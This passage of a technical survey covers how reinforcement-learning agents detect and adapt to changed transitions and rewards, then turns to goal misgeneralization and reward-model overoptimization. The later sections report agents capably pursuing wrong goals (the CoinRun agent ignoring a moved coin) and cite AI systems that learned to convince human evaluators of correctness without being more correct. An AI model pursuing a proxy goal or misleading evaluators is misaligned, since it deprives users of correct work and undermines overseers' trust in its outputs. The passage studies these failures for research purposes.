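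A weaker goal, local stability, can be achieved however the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. It weights the benefit of a better action in a state by how often the current policy visits that state. In the warehouse with a gate, a robot that uses the side door never reaches the junction. The benefit of turning Right there therefore has zero weight, and the robot's policy is locally stable even after shelf B's price rises to 20, although it earns 9 when it could earn 16.2. In a fixed warehouse like this one, some other policy would also be globally stable, but Mandal constructs a responsive environment in which no mixture of policies is.

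### Two explanations for a lower return

Suppose a robot always goes Left and its return falls from 9 to 5.4. Someone may have swapped the entrances or cut shelf A's price from 10 to 6. Going Right would bring the return back to 9 if the entrances were swapped, but would leave it at 5.4 if the price was cut.

The return alone cannot show whether the transitions or the rewards changed. Wibowo and colleagues suggest estimating when an unknown change occurred by comparing average performance in two successive windows and looking for a large enough fall. They caution that such a fall doesn't identify which component changed, or even prove that anything in the environment changed, and they leave the problem of finding the source open.

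Separate models of the transitions and rewards provide more information. The table shows what a robot that keeps going Left would observe.

| Change | Shelf reached | Reward | Return | Transition prediction | Reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrances swapped | B | 6 | 5.4 | Wrong | Correct |
| Shelf A pays 6 | A | 6 | 5.4 | Correct | Wrong |
| Shelf B pays 20 | A | 10 | 9 | Correct | Correct |
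| Swap, and shelf B pays 20 | B | 20 | 18 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first two changes give the same return but different prediction errors. The robot can detect the price cut only if it still receives rewards after deployment. If people scored its work only during training, it will keep arriving at shelf A as expected and won't detect the change.

The reward model also needs the next state as an input. On the wet floor, a model of r(s, a) would become wrong even if only the transitions had changed. If both the floor and the reward for arriving had changed, its average prediction of 0.9 would still be correct. Recording whether each step succeeded reveals both changes. Wibowo and colleagues make the general point that if the record includes the state, observation, action, next state and reward, changes in different components cannot cancel out as long as they affect situations that occur.

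Changes can appear to cancel when part of the record is missing. In the earlier mirrored-camera example, the agent starts on the left less often, but the camera reverses the picture, so each image appears as often as before. Wibowo and colleagues note that the agent may discover the change once it moves, because the picture shows it moving left when it steps right.

Even then, the agent cannot be sure of the cause. If the start positions and camera were unchanged but someone had reversed the controls, a step right would also appear as a move left. With the goal in the middle, the agent would see the same pictures and receive the same rewards under either explanation. But an agent needs to distinguish between causes only if they call for different actions, and here both call for exchanging the left and right commands.

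### Changes that the old policy never encounters

In the third row of the table, both models appear correct because the robot never visits shelf B. It earns its usual 9 and has no evidence that it could earn 18. Better statistics would not reveal this, because the records contain no data about the new price.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study the equivalent problem for transitions. They call a change dormant if every path is as likely as before under the current policy. For example, a robot may have a weak joint that its current task doesn't use. Passive observation gives no information about such a change, so the agent has to try actions outside its usual policy to detect it.

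A new reward can cause an earlier change in transitions to start reducing return. Suppose the Right door jams while the robot is going Left every day. Months later, shelf B's price rises to 20, so the robot turns Right and gets stuck. Its return falls on the day the price changes, although the jammed door caused the fall. The timing of a fall in return can therefore be misleading about its cause.

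Nguyen and Huynh's method looks for weak actuators, the parts that move a robot, before the next task is known. Each test moves one actuator and compares the result with two predictions, one for a healthy actuator and one for a known level of damage. Suppose a healthy actuator would move the robot's arm 10 centimetres and a half-strength one would move it 5, and the arm moves 6. The result is four fifths of the way from the healthy prediction to the damaged one, so the estimated strength is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

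The agent runs its tests in two rounds. In the first, it works out which actuator is weak separately from how weak it is. The strength estimate doesn't affect which tests it chooses or which actuator it suspects, so an error in that estimate cannot mislead the search. In the second round, the agent refines both estimates together and uses the strength estimate to choose the tests.

After the tests, the agent adjusts its commands. If the strength were known to be 0.6, the agent would multiply them by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For every possible task, it also calculates a lower bound on its return and switches to a safe fallback policy if the bound is too low. At a 95% confidence level, the bound is the predicted average return minus about 4.4 standard deviations. This guarantee depends on well-calibrated predictions. The method also assumes that at most one actuator has changed, and the agent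 is told its new reward instead of having to detect it.

### What recent detectors can attribute

Some detectors look for only one kind of change. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares sequences of an agent's experience to find changes in the transitions. This is fairly easy if the policy and the transitions are deterministic, because if a fixed policy starts visiting new states, the transitions have probably changed. With random transitions or actions, the sequences vary even when the transitions haven't changed. This approach would miss a price change that didn't affect the robot's path.

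Monitoring rewards should eventually reveal any change that lowers the return. But *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward sequences are often noisy, which makes detectors less stable and slower to identify real changes. It also treats detecting a change and deciding how to respond as separate steps.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) tests the rewards and transitions directly. Its method works with an ordinary learning algorithm in an environment that changes abruptly and then stays fixed for a while. At regular intervals, the method inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and it uses these episodes only to look for changes.

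The method keeps a history of rewards for every combination of state, action and step in the episode. For each combination, it also keeps a history for each possible next state, adding a 1 when the agent reaches that state and a 0 otherwise. It raises an alarm when the average of any history changes. The warehouse has four states (the junction, the two shelves and the end), two actions and two steps, so the method keeps 16 reward histories and 64 transition histories.

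Random probing lets the robot discover the new price at shelf B with only a modest loss of earnings. In the original warehouse, a probing episode earns an average of 7.2 instead of 9. One such episode every 20 days reduces earnings by 0.09 a day and takes the robot to shelf B about once every 40 days, while missing the new price reduces earnings by 9 a day. In a larger building, random actions might almost never reach a distant room. The guarantee therefore requires that probing can reach every place where a change may occur, and that successive changes are far enough apart.

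Under these conditions, with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in T episodes, the method's regret grows as

√(SAH³NT)

apart from logarithmic factors. This compares the learner with the best policy for each episode, a stricter standard than the best fixed policy. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a better rate. The result doesn't conflict with the exponential difficulty of the combination lock, where the transitions change every night and N is about as large as T.

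Gerogiannis and colleagues also examined MASTER, an earlier method that looks for violations of the learner's expected performance. They calculate that in their simplest experiments MASTER would need more than 10^19 episodes before its detector could react. They also report an error in the proof of its regret guarantee.

Each DARLING alarm comes from either a reward history or a transition history for a particular state, action and step. The method responds to every alarm in the same way, by resetting the learning algorithm and all the histories, so after a price change the robot would have to start learning again even though the doors still lead to the same shelves. The source of an alarm can also be misleading because the reward histories do not distinguish between next states. A wet floor would change both kinds of history even if R stayed the same.

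*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) takes a less drastic approach. Its method trains one model to predict observations and another to predict rewards, then gives the agent a bonus proportional to their errors. The bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring places that have changed, and it helped PPO recover from severe changes that PPO could not handle alone. The two errors could help identify whether transitions or rewards changed, but the method combines them into one bonus. The agent must also encounter a change before it can receive a bonus for it, so a robot that never goes near shelf B gets no bonus for the new price.

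### Representing both kinds of change

An agent can also learn in advance how its environment tends to vary. *AdaRL*, a 2021 method by Huang and colleagues, describes each environment with three short lists of numbers, called change factors, one each for what is specific to its transitions, rewards and observations. All environments share the rest of the model.

The agent first collects data in several source environments and learns the shared model, the change factors, and which variables affect which others. It then trains a policy that takes the relevant factors as inputs. In a new environment, it needs only enough data to estimate the factors, and can then use the policy without further training. The observation factors help the agent infer the state but are not inputs to the policy, because a new camera doesn't change the best action in a given state.

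Huang and colleagues prove that if the agent observes the full state, data from several environments are enough to identify which parts of the state have changed transitions and whether the reward function has changed, even if the change factors are hidden. The proof assumes that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure, which rules out effects that cancel exactly.

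The experiments used the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the video game Pong. In one Cartpole test, the agent observed the state directly and had 50 samples from the new environment, where both gravity and the cart's mass had changed.

| Method | Score with new values inside the training range | Score with new values outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model trained on all source environments | 365 | 337 |
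| AdaRL without the learned structure | 1,157 | 596 |
| AdaRL | 1,428 | 689 |
| Training entirely in the new environment | 1,984 | 939 |

The results support estimating a few factors instead of relearning everything, at least in small tasks. They are weaker evidence on how to tell changed transitions from changed rewards, because gravity and mass are both part of the transitions. Huang and colleagues tested changed rewards in Pong, where the reward depended on how far from the centre of the paddle the ball landed.

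AdaRL's reward function takes the current state and action but not the next state, so a wet floor would alter both the transition factors and the reward factors. Giving the reward one step later, as in the warehouse, avoids this. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to factors that change over time, including during an episode.

A planner can also act before it knows what changed. The framework in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, described earlier, allows this by tracking the probabilities of states and possible changes. It has to track them jointly because each new observation depends on both.

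Suppose the warehouse robot can see its reward but not which shelf it has reached. Before setting out, it assigns a probability of 10% to swapped entrances, 5% to a cut in shelf A's price from 10 to 6, and 85% to no change. It goes Left and receives 6, so something has changed. The probability of a swap is now 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and the probability of a price cut is one third.

Going Left again would be worth 5.4 in either case. Going Right would be worth 9 after a swap and 5.4 after a price cut, or 7.8 on average, so the robot should go Right before it knows which change occurred. It can then identify the change from its next reward, which will be 10 if the entrances are swapped and 6 if shelf A's price has fallen.

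In the framework, changes affect the state variables, while the reward function stays fixed. To include a price cut, a designer has to make the price a state variable. The rule "the reward is the price of the item" then stays the same when the price changes.

Some causes remain impossible to tell apart. In an example from the paper, someone alters a fair coin so that it lands heads 75% of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. Both produce the same results, so the agent cannot identify the mechanism from them, but it doesn't need to if it only has to predict the next toss.

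The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. The planner can consider only the changes on its list. If the list contains only swapped entrances and a cut at shelf A, the robot cannot represent a new price at shelf B.

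## Experiments that change one part of the environment at a time

Researchers who change an environment themselves know which part they altered, so they can compare how different changes affect the same agent. The results depend heavily on when the change happens, how large it is and what the researchers measure.

### Five changes in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues found no earlier study that changed each of the five components in their taxonomy within one environment while the agent kept learning, so they ran one. Their agent moves around a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. It can step in four directions or stay still, and it sees only the cells around it.

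They trained agents with three standard algorithms for 400 episodes and made one change after episode 250, with five runs for each combination. DQN learns action values and keeps reusing stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust their policies using only recent experience. The changes were:

- The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- The obstacles, which had stood still, moved one cell at every step.
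- The rewards for a move, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target went from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1.
- The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions.
- The agent rounded the numbers it used to choose an action.

The table gives the success rate, averaged over the five runs, for the transition change and the reward change.

| Algorithm | Change | Before | Average after | Lowest | At the end |
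|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Transitions | 0.958 | 0.804 | 0.660 | 0.912 |
| DQN | Rewards | 0.958 | 0.747 | 0.456 | 0.684 |
| A2C | Transitions | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.408 | 0.436 |
| A2C | Rewards | 0.813 | 0.626 | 0.532 | 0.608 |
| PPO | Transitions | 0.734 | 0.458 | 0.292 | 0.404 |
| PPO | Rewards | 0.734 | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.620 |

Of the five changes, DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but they harmed PPO most. A2C's final performance was also lowest after this change. It improved briefly when the obstacles began to move and then declined, so the harm may have come partly from what it learned afterwards. Results varied widely between runs, and several differences between the algorithms are small compared with this variation.

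DQN ended lowest after the start-state change, with a success rate of 0.484. A new starting position does not change the correct actions for an agent that sees the whole grid, but this agent sees only nearby cells, and much of a 900-cell grid with ten obstacles looks alike. If the target is above the old starting positions and to the left of the new ones, the correct action for the same empty view changes from up to left. An agent without memory would therefore face some concept shift as well as covariate shift.

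The target stayed in the same place, so the reward change did not give the agents a new objective. The penalty for each move became 1,000 times as large while the reward for reaching the target fell to a tenth of its earlier value, so the change was more than a rescaling of the rewards. Ignoring discounting, the total reward for a trip of 40 moves to the target fell from 10 − 0.004 = 9.996 to 1 − 4 = −3.

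If staying still is penalized as much as moving, the agent should still head for the target, because waiting only adds to the total penalty. If staying still carries no penalty, an agent more than ten moves away should never set out, and the success rate would count this correct decision as a failure. The experiment therefore tests how the algorithms handle different rewards for the same task, using a success rate that may not match those rewards.

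### Changes to a trained agent and changes to its training

Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, also disturbs one part of the problem at a time. Wibowo and colleagues compare its results for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns rewards for running, with zero-mean noise that had a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15.

| Noise added to | When | Return with noise of 0.10 | Return with noise of 0.15 |
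|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Evaluation | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | Evaluation | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards | Training | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Without noise, the return was 5,751. The action noise enters after the policy chooses an action, so it changes where that action leads and counts as a transition change. The lower level of action noise reduced the return by 34%, while training with reward noise raised it by 18%.

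The 34% and 18% figures are not comparable. The 34% measures how sensitive one policy was to action noise added only after training. The 18% is the difference between two policies, one of which was trained with reward noise and then run without it.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 also affects rewards and actions differently. HalfCheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps, so the original policy earned about 5.8 per step, and reward noise of 0.10 is less than 2% of that. The reward noise mostly cancels over an episode, leaving a typical error of about 3 in a return of 5,751. Action noise disturbs the robot's joints at every step, and the policy must then act from the altered state.

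The reward noise also leaves the best policy unchanged, so this test does not include a new objective. The 18% gain might come from chance differences between training runs or from an effect of the noise on learning. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusion about the gain's statistical significance.

Chen and colleagues apply the reward disturbances in RobustRLlib only during training and then test the agents on the original task, because a trained policy with fixed weights doesn't use rewards to choose its actions. They add random noise or a constant to the rewards, or hold the rewards back and release them every 4 to 64 steps. These tests measure whether an agent can learn its original task from faulty feedback.

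Adding a constant to the reward can change the objective when episodes can end early. If a hopping robot receives an extra 0.5 at every step, it has more to gain from staying upright, because a fall ends the episode and the robot receives no further reward.

### Robust methods under changed and combined conditions

Chen and colleagues have much more evidence on changes in transitions. In their main comparison, they trained 14 robust and six standard algorithms on the original tasks, with five runs each, then fixed the policies and tested them under 220 settings. Most settings changed physical properties such as gravity, friction, body shape or motor strength. The robust methods' average lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 roughly corresponds to random play and 100 to a strong reference agent.

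Part of this lead comes from the algorithms the robust methods build on. Three offline methods that use a learned model to generate possible futures scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they extend (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 4.9).

A separate test with 44 settings on a hopping robot compared how methods handled different kinds of disturbance. Two methods did best under the kind they were designed for and also under one they were not. DR-SAC, which trains under randomly varied physics, did best under changed dynamics and when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Longer training may have contributed to ATLA-SA-PPO's lead, since it trained for about 5 million steps, following its original configuration,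 while most of the other PPO methods trained for 2 million.

Chen and colleagues then tested the strongest online and offline methods under several disturbances at once, on a hopping robot and a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. On both tasks, the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance and left each method with less than half its original score. Among single disturbances, changes in dynamics lowered scores the most. Delays came second for the hopping robot and lowered its score by about two thirds. Moving the goal lowered the robot arm's score by about a quarter.

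This ranking depends on how large the researchers made each change. For the robot arm, the dynamics setting multiplied the masses of the arm's parts by factors of 0.03 to 32 and its joint damping by factors of 0.02 to 1,800, while the goal moved by 25 centimetres. The ranges come from earlier work on transferring policies from simulation to real robots, so they are reasonable for that purpose, but they do not make the two changes equally large. None of these combined tests changes the reward signal itself, so the moved goal is the closest they come to a new objective.

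### Why offline learning can be insensitive to wrong rewards

Qiao and colleagues tested how wrong rewards affect offline learning across two environments. They replaced the rewards in a randomly chosen 30% of the source records with random numbers between −1 and 1. To their surprise, this did not significantly affect the performance of their own method, DROCO, or of the three methods they compared it with.

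Simple averaging may explain part of this result. Suppose a step's true reward is r. The random replacements average zero, so the average recorded reward for that step becomes

0.7 × r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r

A step worth 2 now averages 1.4 and a step worth 1 averages 0.7, so the first is still twice as good. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Because the target records kept their correct rewards, the factor lies between 0.7 and 1, depending on the mix of records. It need not vary much from one situation to another, so with enough data an agent can learn nearly the same policy even though a large share of its reward labels are wrong.

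The way these methods choose actions also helps. DROCO learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average. If the rewards contained no information, the weights would be roughly equal and the agent would copy the recorded actions. An agent that copies a skilled policy's actions can do well without any rewards.

Qiao and colleagues themselves point to the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning, a term Li and colleagues used in 2023. If the data mostly show a robot running upright, falling over leads to states that the data rarely cover. A method that assigns low values to states outside its data will avoid them, so the agent stays upright because of where the data came from, whatever rewards they contain.

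These explanations give no reason to expect the agent to cope well with a new objective. If the robot had to run backwards, the new rewards would differ systematically from the old ones, so the differences would not average out. An agent that stays close to its records would keep running forwards, and its insensitivity to wrong rewards could make it slow to respond to correct ones.

Errors in the recorded states harmed the methods much more. When Qiao and colleagues shifted the states in 30% of the source records by random amounts of up to one standard deviation, DROCO's average score over eight pairs of datasets was 41.7, compared with 74.4 with intact data. Rescaling the observations raised the lower score to 48.7. A wrong state corrupts the record of where an action led, and this error doesn't reduce to a common factor as the random rewards do.

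DROCO also remained sensitive to new transitions after training. On a simulated running robot, the mildest extra restriction on its joints reduced the score by 19%, and the mildest change in body shape reduced it by 42%. Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the source data, which included restricted joints but no altered bodies. These results don't show whether changed transitions or changed rewards are more harmful, because the transitions changed after the policy was trained, whereas the wrong rewards were in only part of its training data.

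### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, both changes should occur at the same point, either after training or while the agent is still learning. They should also be the same size, which can be arranged in the warehouse because the best returns are known. After the entrances are swapped, a robot that always goes Left earns 3.6 less than the best return. Raising shelf B's price to 14 instead would produce the same gap, since going Right would be worth 12.6 and the robot would still earn 9.

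The robot would then earn 71% of the best possible return after the price change and 60% after the swap. A price of about 16.7 would make the two percentages equal. Researchers can reasonably use either method if they say which, and testing changes of several sizes makes the result depend less on that choice.

When the reward changes, performance has to be measured against the new objective. If shelf B's price rises, the robot's return and its old success rate stay the same, but its return as a share of the best now possible falls. Measuring return as a share of the best possible also helps when transitions change. Chen and colleagues score every setting of a task against the same two reference returns, so if stronger gravity lowers the return of even the best policy, part of the fall in the score comes from the task being harder. Training another agent in the changed environment would provide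 a better reference.

Researchers also need to report the immediate drop and the later recovery separately, because a change can affect one without the other. A new reward cannot affect what an agent does until the agent has learned from it. In the grid world, the reward change had no measurable immediate effect on DQN's success rate, which later fell to 0.456.

Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect separately, but all their values lie between −0.020 and 0.004. They seem to have calculated these from a success rate averaged over the previous 50 episodes, which a single episode can change by at most 0.02. If so, the value of −0.020 for DQN after the start-state change means that all five runs failed their first episode, which is the largest drop this measure can show. Testing the agent for many episodes before it resumes learning would give a clearer figure.

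For recovery, they propose a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. It first adjusts the average success rate after the change for the average before it:

F = after + (before − after) × (1 − after)/(2 − after)

It then combines F with the success rate at the end and a penalty for slow recovery:

score = √(F × end) / [1 + T × (1 − end + lowest) × (1 − end)]

T is the share of the 150 remaining episodes that the agent needed to get from its lowest point to a success rate of 0.90. It is 1 if the agent needed to recover and never did, and 0 if it did not need to recover. For DQN, T was 0.84 after the transition change and 0.66 after the reward change. The corresponding values were 0.45 and 0.61 for A2C, and 0.39 and 0.54 for PPO.

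The score favours agents that did well before the change. An agent that falls from 1 to an average of 0.5 gets an F of 0.67, while one that rises from 0 to 0.5 gets 0.33. This helped DQN, which had the highest success rate when the environment changed. The recovery threshold had a similar effect, because A2C and PPO were below 0.90 before the change and had to exceed their earlier performance to count as recovered.

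Wibowo and colleagues avoided some of these problems by including a control group without any change. DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes averaged 0.687 without a change and 0.616 with the transition change. The two conditions were the same for the first 250 episodes, so the whole difference arose in the last 150, where it amounts to 0.071 × 400/150, or about 0.19. Comparing DQN only with its own earlier success rate gives a loss of 0.15. The control matters even more for an agent that is still improving. PPO's average success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.756 after its view shifted, but it was still lower than it would have been without the change.

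## When the reward is unchanged but the agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent's return can also fall even when the reward function hasn't changed and the agent is as skilled as before. The agent may have learned to pursue something that earned reward in training only because it coincided with what the designers wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their formal definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

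### CoinRun with a moved coin

In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

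An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

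Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates the value of each state, gave the highest values to states just before the wall. The coin had no discernible effect on these estimates. The critic and the actor, the part that chooses actions, had therefore learned different wrong goals.

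### Why this looks like a reward change

During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, so the agent had no reason to prefer either. It learned whichever was easier for its network and training method. In the new levels, the two goals required different behavior.

Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 in both the training and test levels, so the reward function is unchanged. Moving a visible coin changes only the start state, which makes this covariate shift, but the agent never saw the coin outside its usual position during training.

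To an observer, this failure looks as though the reward had changed. A reward model that had learned "the right-hand end gives 10" would make errors in the new levels, while a transition model could remain accurate. In the warehouse example, the same pattern of errors indicated a price cut. An engineer who concluded here that the reward had changed would be wrong about the cause, although new rewarded experience would help in either case.

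An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

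Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Those systems did well on their training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent does badly on its own once the coin moves.

### Losing the goal and losing the capability

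An agent that has memorized one route through a maze might wander aimlessly from a new starting point, which is a capability failure. An agent that walks efficiently to where the goal used to be is still capable but is pursuing the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is pursuing a goal by comparing two explanations of its path. Either the agent is trying to reach a particular cell, or it reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. They calculated which explanation made the path more probable, using constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid. With equal prior odds, the probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths to the old goal and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The test shows that the definition works in a simple case, but the calculation is impractical in large environments.

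They suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the transitions, and goals to understanding the reward. The two sometimes overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that set targets for themselves and judge whether they can reach them. To judge this, an agent must know its own capabilities, but the judgement also determines which targets it pursues, so better judgement reduces both capability failures and goal failures.

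### Whether a better transition model makes a wrong goal worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a thought experiment to explain why the distinction matters. An agent plans with separate models of the transitions and the reward. A better transition model would normally make it more capable in new situations. But if its reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

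We can check the argument with the original warehouse, where shelf A gives 10 and shelf B gives 6. Suppose the robot's reward model wrongly predicts 20 for shelf B. If the robot knows nothing about the doors, it picks one at random and earns 7.2 on average. With a perfect transition model, it heads for shelf B every day and earns 5.4 on average. If the reward model instead predicts 12 for shelf A and 6 for shelf B, the better transition model raises the robot's average earnings from 7.2 to 9. The argument therefore holds when the error in the reward model changes which outcome the agent prefers and that outcome is worse than what a less competent agent would reach.

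CoinRun doesn't meet the second condition. The trained agent was better at going right than the random baseline, and it collected slightly more coins because many of them lay on its way. A direct test would compare agents with the same wrong goal and different levels of skill, but this comparison does show that competence at a wrong goal can increase the true reward when that goal overlaps with the intended one. When the goals conflict, the possible harm is greater because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

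### Which goal the agent learns

More recently, researchers have tried to predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

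The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between these objects. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, but colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Which feature dominates may depend on the network and the objects.

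Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn:

- Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each.
- When training switches to a red diamond, "red" already contributes 0.5. The missing 0.5 is divided equally, so "red" rises to 0.75 and "diamond" gets only 0.25.
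- "Cross" keeps its 0.5, because no object in the second stage has that shape.

The agent now values a red cross at 1.25 and a red diamond at 1, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. An agent trained only on the red diamond would have valued "diamond" at 0.5. The second stage changes the reward, and success on the new task would not show that the old goal still influences the agent.

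The full model also allows for features that the network learns at different speeds or confuses with each other. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one run for each training sequence.

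### Training on levels that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals conflict. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. But rare exceptions are not always enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the goals conflict in 1% of levels, ignoring the true goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

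*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes minimizing regret on the worst levels instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the true goal, these are the levels where the true goal and the wrong one require different behavior, however rare they were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels, provided it can see which level it is in.

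The experiments used three kinds of maze. Standard training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until levels that separated the goals made up about 10% of training in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share. The strongest one, which edited levels and was given the best possible return for each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

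When that method had to estimate the best possible return from experience, it did worse than standard training in the maze with keys and chests. High returns were hard to achieve by chance in the important levels, so the adversary underestimated the regret there. The method also assumes that designers can train the agent in levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

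Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without rewards from the new levels. Their method compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose one, and after training on it the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. This is a company's test of its own proprietary algorithm on one game, but it shows that a little human input can be enough once the possible goals are explicit.

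### Reward models and covariate shift

In the CoinRun experiment, the designers could write down the reward. When companies train language models to write good answers, they often have to learn it from people's judgements. In the usual procedure, a model writes pairs of responses to prompts and people choose the better response in each pair. A reward model learns to give each response a score R so that

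P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

For example, if people prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's score should be 1.39 higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

As a language model improves through training against a reward model, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. This is covariate shift for the reward model, because people would still judge any given response the same way. The reward model's scores may keep rising while the quality of the responses stagnates or falls, a problem known as overoptimization.

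Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weighting to the old comparisons. Write π_old for the model that wrote the responses and π_new for the current one. The weight of a comparison in which A won is

w = [p(prompt) π_new(A) π_new(B) P(A preferred to B)] / [p(prompt) π_old(A) π_old(B) P(A preferred to B)]

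The prompt frequencies and people's preferences are the same above and below the line, so they cancel:

w = [π_new(A) π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) π_old(B)]

If the current model is four times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 2. The developers know both models' probabilities, so they can retrain the reward model without collecting new responses or judgements.

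Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on writing summaries, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A small language model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% with their method. However, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to limit variance. This turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007, so the old comparisons counted almost equally.

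Much of the gain came from another part of the method. Standard training penalizes the language model for moving far from its original version, while the new method penalizes it for moving far from a more recent version. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three. The results support the view that covariate shift contributes to overoptimization, but they are weaker evidence that reweighting fixes it.

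*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also addresses a change in the responses, but it does so by adapting the reward model to the current model's responses throughout training.

### When people's preferences change

If people start to prefer different responses, the correct score for the same response changes, which is concept shift. P(A preferred to B) then no longer cancels, and the weight has an extra factor:

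P_new(A preferred to B) / P_old(A preferred to B)

Suppose people compared a long summary with a short one 100 times and chose the long one 80 times. The long summary's score should then be 1.39 higher than the short one's. If only 30% of people later prefer the long summary, its score should be 0.85 lower. The language model's probabilities contain no information about this change, so someone has to ask people again to get the 30% figure needed to calculate the extra factor.

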